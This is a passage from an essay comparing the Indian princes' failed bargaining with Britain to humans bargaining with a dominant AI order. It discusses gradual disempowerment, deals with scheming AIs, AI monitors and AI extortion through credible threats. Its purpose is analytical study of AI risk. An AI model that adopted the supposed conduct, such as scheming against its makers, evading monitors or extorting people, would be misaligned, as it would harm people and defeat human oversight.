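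A ruler with popular support could have warned Britain that his people would resist a bad settlement. Congress could make that kind of threat because provincial governors feared losing ministers backed by an elected majority. A prince who threatened to withdraw his co-operation had no such backing, and by 1938 some of his subjects might have been demonstrating against him.

Ashton concludes that Britain's policy of leaving the rulers alone turned them from potential allies into a serious liability. If so, the policy also reduced the value of their co-operation. Britain had wanted the princes in the federation to balance Congress, but princes who needed rescuing from their own subjects could not do this very well.

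Popular support alone would not have won the princes their terms. Mysore and Travancore had representative assemblies, though with limited powers, but Britain gave their rulers no better guarantee than it gave other princes. The princes had also failed to limit paramountcy in the 1920s, long before protests spread through the states.

### Which explanations account for most of the record?

| Rank | Explanation | What it accounts for best | What it leaves unexplained |
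|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on Britain for protection | The failure to limit paramountcy in the 1920s and in 1932; the lack of any reward for refusing in 1939; the rulers' weakness in 1947 | Why they refused in 1939 |
| 2 | Promises Britain could not bind itself to keep | The repeated demand for a tribunal; the refusal of 1939 | Why Britain would not define paramountcy when it was strong |
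| 3 | Separate bargaining | The separate cases of 1928; the split over the Constituent Assembly in 1947 | The unanimous resolution at Bombay |
| 4 | Weak support among subjects | The rulers' growing need for protection after 1937; their poor position in 1947 | The failures of the 1920s |
| 5 | Leaving the work to others | The Chamber's lack of staff | Most of the dispute over federation |

The order of the top two causes is debatable. Britain's inability to make a reliable promise better explains why the princes blocked the federation. Dependence comes first because it covers a longer period and explains why blocking the federation gained them so little. Weak popular support was partly a cause of that dependence, and someone who counted it that way would rank it higher than fourth.

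The princes were often divided, but there is not much evidence that they would have won their terms by bargaining together. Separate bargaining therefore does not deserve a higher place among the reasons they failed.

### Were Hyderabad and Mysore wrong to bargain alone?

Hyderabad and Mysore had sensible reasons to stay out of the Chamber. Hyderabad would have had one vote among 120 members, and other rulers had nothing to gain from its claims to Berar and a port. Mysore wanted relief from a tribute that many states did not pay. A common programme would probably have given these demands low priority.

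Mysore's approach partly worked. By the autumn of 1938 Sir Mirza Ismail had reached a deal on the tribute, but the relief was part of the terms for joining the federation, and Mysore never joined. Separate bargaining suited money but not guarantees, because Britain could give one state more money without changing its relations with all of them. Even the Nizam could not get a guarantee for himself.

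Their independence may have hurt the other rulers. The best time for a joint demand was the winter of 1930–31, when Britain needed the princes most. But Ismail cared more about tribute than paramountcy, and Sir Akbar Hydari was trying to keep the federal centre weak. At Simla in 1932 Hydari helped defeat the binding tribunal, though Britain would probably not have accepted it anyway.

In 1939 Hyderabad did work with the other states. Hydari led the committee whose objections the princes adopted at Bombay, but Britain held to its terms. This was an imperfect test of what unity could achieve, because some rulers were still willing to join the federation and the war began less than three months later. But it suggests that Hyderabad and Mysore had lost little by bargaining separately.

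## What can the case suggest about people bargaining with a dominant AI order?

If AI systems ran most of the world's economy and armed forces while parliaments, courts and ministries carried on much as before, governments would still have formal authority but would have to negotiate with those systems over land, energy, income and legal rights. They would be somewhat like the princes, who had thrones and treaties but could not make Britain do anything. The comparison is loose, but it gives fairly good support to one lesson, that a guarantee depends on whoever has to keep it, and weaker support to three others.

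This situation could arise without a seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, elections and consumer choice could survive while people's influence faded. A government funded by AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

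### Who is the stronger party?

Most proposals for agreements between people and AI systems put people in Britain's position. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs whose goals conflict with their makers' goals but that are too weak to take over. Humans would pay such an AI to help them stop more dangerous ones later. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the AI might receive money or computing power in return for working honestly or turning itself in.

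In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests paying an AI after a fixed term of good behaviour if humans can verify that it complied. Nardo limits the idea to AIs "lacking decisive strategic advantage".

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that humans and AIs are more evenly matched. They argue that under present law a company would switch off or reprogram an AI that did not share its goals, so each side would have reason to strike first. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, while humans would still write the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that this remedy would fail with an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also leaves out AIs far stronger than humans, comparing a conflict with them to people stepping on anthills.

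Two economic models put AI in the stronger position. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when people would avoid catastrophe, a much lower standard.

No author appears to have used the Indian princes in this debate, so the comparison has not yet been criticised. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on past parallels to the dangers of AI, comes closest by treating the East India Company as a template for AI systems that begin as commercial tools and end up governing.

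### A seat without leverage

The Chamber of Princes gave the rulers a voice but not the limit on paramountcy they wanted. In Mohseni's model, people can get good terms from an AI that does not care about them only if they supply something it needs or can damage it when talks fail. A seat on a council gives them neither ability, so a council of human governments might do no better than the Chamber did.

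The model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and the AI. Suppose new technology makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. The AI would give up that fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without human help. If it could produce at least 80 per cent of its full output alone, it would accept no agreement that left people better off than before.

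If people could also destroy a tenth of the AI's potential output, the limit would rise to 90 per cent. But as the AI became more productive, the same damage would destroy a smaller share of its output, and the limit would fall back towards 80 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein suggest maintaining such a threat with an emergency system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips. They think using it might hurt AIs badly while doing people only modest harm. The princes had no equivalent, because anything that weakened Britain also weakened their own protection.

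A voice can still be worth having, as when the Chamber's Standing Committee persuaded officials to discuss subjects such as aviation that they would once have settled alone. A group can also sometimes be safe without political rights. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trade.

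The princes' real leverage came from the 1935 Act, which stopped the federation from starting without them. If an AI order offered people a council, they would do well to ask what the order could not do without their consent.

### Separate deals

Hyderabad and Mysore expected to do better by bargaining alone, and Mysore negotiated relief from its tribute. Countries with chip factories or spare electricity might expect the same. In Mohseni's model, their success would depend on whether the AI could buy chips or electricity elsewhere.

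Suppose three identical countries could each supply an AI with electricity worth 100 to it, and each would sell for anything above 10. If the AI needs only one supplier, the countries will undercut one another until the price is close to 10. If they sell jointly, they can hold out for much more.

Britain could not easily play the princes off against each other, because the federation needed many of them to join at once. Human governments might be easier to divide than the princes were if an AI order needed only a few governments to cooperate.

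A country with something irreplaceable might do very well while others do badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, that group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else comes to depend much earlier on the AI's goodwill, and on how the small group treats them.

The princes' united refusal in 1939 won them nothing, so their history is poor evidence for the usual advice to stand together, which helps only a group that has something valuable to withhold.

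### What a guarantee is worth

The princes relied on Britain, which first doubted its promises to them and later gave them up. People who relied on a promise from an AI order would also risk it becoming unable or unwilling to keep that promise.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise to leave the other side alone, such as a promise not to switch off an AI, is hard to believe. It benefits one side at the other's expense, so the side that made it will be tempted to break it later. The princes' treaty rights were much like this. Humans and AIs also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

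One recommendation is to make small trades, repeated over a long period. In a numerical example, each round of honest trade adds 4 to both sides. A side that attacks while the other is still trading gets 10 and ends the game, leaving the other with nothing. One round of trade is worth less than an attack, but three rounds are worth 12. Each side must also trust the other to keep trading, because if both attack at the start, each gets only 2.

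This fits part of the princes' experience, since Britain was readier to bargain over money than over guarantees. But trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains from it, and Britain had little use for the princes once it decided to leave India. In Mohseni's model, an AI's gains from dealing with people shrink to nothing as it becomes independent of them. Laws do not solve the problem, because someone has to enforce them, and if that is another AI, people depend on how much it cares about them.

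Thompson is more hopeful. He argues that an AI nobody can punish may still leave people enough to go on producing, so that it can take a share of next year's output. People could also refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless the AI paid in advance. The princes could not make this threat, since Britain did not depend on what they produced. The argument also requires human output to remain worth taking, which Mohseni doubts.

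Redwood Research argues that an AI unsure whether humans will keep their word must receive better terms to make up for the risk. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that they will, a promised payment of 40 is worth no more to it than a certain payment of 10. The AI may also find that chance hard to judge. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable to deception because humans have so much control over them. A human government could find it just as hard to judge the promises of a much more capable AI.

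Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that AI companies adopt rules that would let a model trust the companies' offers. British officials were under no such rule when dealing with the princes, and they hid their doubts about treaty rights from them.

Guarantees are probably easier to obtain early. Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the development of more independent ones. Leading princes did almost the opposite when they offered to federate before settling paramountcy. Their offer was conditional, but it immediately gave Britain much of the political benefit.

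### Leaders and their people

Few princes could threaten Britain with popular resistance the way Congress could. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, human governments could gradually end up in the princes' position. If their revenue came from AI, they would need their citizens' consent less, and might have few citizens willing to support them in a dispute.

But popular support mattered in India because Britain needed Indians to run the provinces and keep order. A general strike would disrupt an AI order only if that order still depended on human work. This lesson therefore seems most useful during a transition, and could stop applying afterwards.

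A ruler could also have other sources of strength. The India Forum describes Tukoji Rao Holkar of Indore as "every inch an autocrat", but he invested in railways and a cotton mill, his revenues grew steadily, and the British found him difficult to bully.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The princes could refuse federation in 1939 and still keep what they had, but people bargaining with a dominant AI order might not be able to. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. An AI that could outbid people for land and energy would make them poorer even without a war.

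The closer parallel may therefore be the summer of 1947, when a ruler who refused India's terms could not go back to the old arrangement with Britain. But an AI that could get everything it wanted without affecting what people had would leave them free to refuse its terms, as Mohseni accepts.

Britain was also answerable to voters. Its promise not to press the princes came from a quarrel among Conservatives, and an AI order might face no comparable opposition. British power in India was declining too, so a prince could hope to get better terms by waiting, and the terms India offered in 1947 were better on some points. AI systems would probably be getting stronger, so Goldstein expects bargains with them to suffer from the commitment problem that Fearon described.

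Congress, which was not a party to the accession talks, did much to decide how they ended. In an AI order, other people could have similar influence, particularly those who owned or directed the systems. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the real bargaining partner is whoever controls it. StratNews Global's *Code Not Cannons* similarly compares technology companies to the East India Company.

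The safeguards the princes wanted could also have shielded them, as autocrats, from pressure to reform, so their failure was not plainly a loss for their subjects. A government bargaining with an AI order might likewise get terms that kept it in office but did little for its citizens. But if people as a whole were the weaker party, their defeat would not free any larger human population from its rulers.

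AI systems might also be divided. Thompson argues that if rival AIs competed for human output, people could leave any that took too much, so each would have reason to take less. The princes had no rival empire to join. In Mohseni's model, competition helps people only up to a point, because no AI will give more for human help than it is worth to that AI.

Competition among AIs could even make things worse if those that keep more for themselves spread faster. Suppose generous AIs give people a fifth of the resources they control, while selfish ones keep everything unless monitors catch them, in which case they lose it all. The monitors must then catch at least one in five selfish AIs to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are themselves AIs, some of them may turn selfish too, and detection will get worse as selfish AIs become more common.

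AI systems might make commitments that Britain could not. One British government could reverse another's policy, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as devices for carrying out promises, even under complicated conditions. Such agents might provide the binding guarantee that the princes never obtained, but they could also make threats more believable and so help an AI extort concessions.

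People are building AI systems and may be able to make them care about human welfare, whereas the princes did not design the British Empire. Mohseni concludes that once people have no leverage, they will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares enough about them. The history of the princes does not show how to make an AI care that much.

### Other cases that could test the lessons

The princes' experience is a single case. It shows that the right to refuse an agreement does not always bring better terms, but it cannot show how often such a right fails. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) similarly warns that one set of conquests "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive".

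More cases would help only if they included some that ended well for the weaker side. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs past harms with thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong, so it cannot show how often weaker groups came through safely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claims more broadly that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. This may be true, but testing it would require a fair sample of unequal relationships.

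The princes' history allows some comparisons, such as Hyderabad with Mysore or 1939 with 1947. But Britain shaped the choices in all of them, and the rulers knew what had happened to one another, so cases from elsewhere would be more independent tests.

| Possible lesson | Case to compare | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| A forum may give a voice without leverage | The French Estates-General, 1789 | The king summoned it because he needed money, and within two months many of its members had claimed national authority |
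| The best-placed members may prefer separate deals | Bavaria's entry into the German Empire, 1870–71 | Bavaria won special rights, so historians could ask whether smaller states lost by this |
| A guarantee depends on the guarantor | The Gulf rulers under British protection, 1968–71 | Britain announced that it would leave, but the ruling families survived and most of the states formed a federation |
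| Leaders without popular support bargain badly | The Malay rulers, 1946–48 | Britain took away most of their sovereignty, then retreated after mass protests by Malays |

The Gulf case limits how broadly the lesson about guarantees applies, because those rulers lost their protector and were not ruined. They may have survived because they had oil, or because they faced no movement as strong as Congress. The Malay case is perhaps the best comparison of the four, since it also involved hereditary rulers dealing with Britain in the 1940s. The main difference was that many Malays publicly supported their rulers, though Britain had other reasons to compromise, including its need for local co-operation.

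None of these cases can show what happens when the stronger side no longer needs people, because every empire and kingdom has depended on human work. Mohseni therefore uses working animals as a comparison. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but the animals could not foresee the change or negotiate over it.
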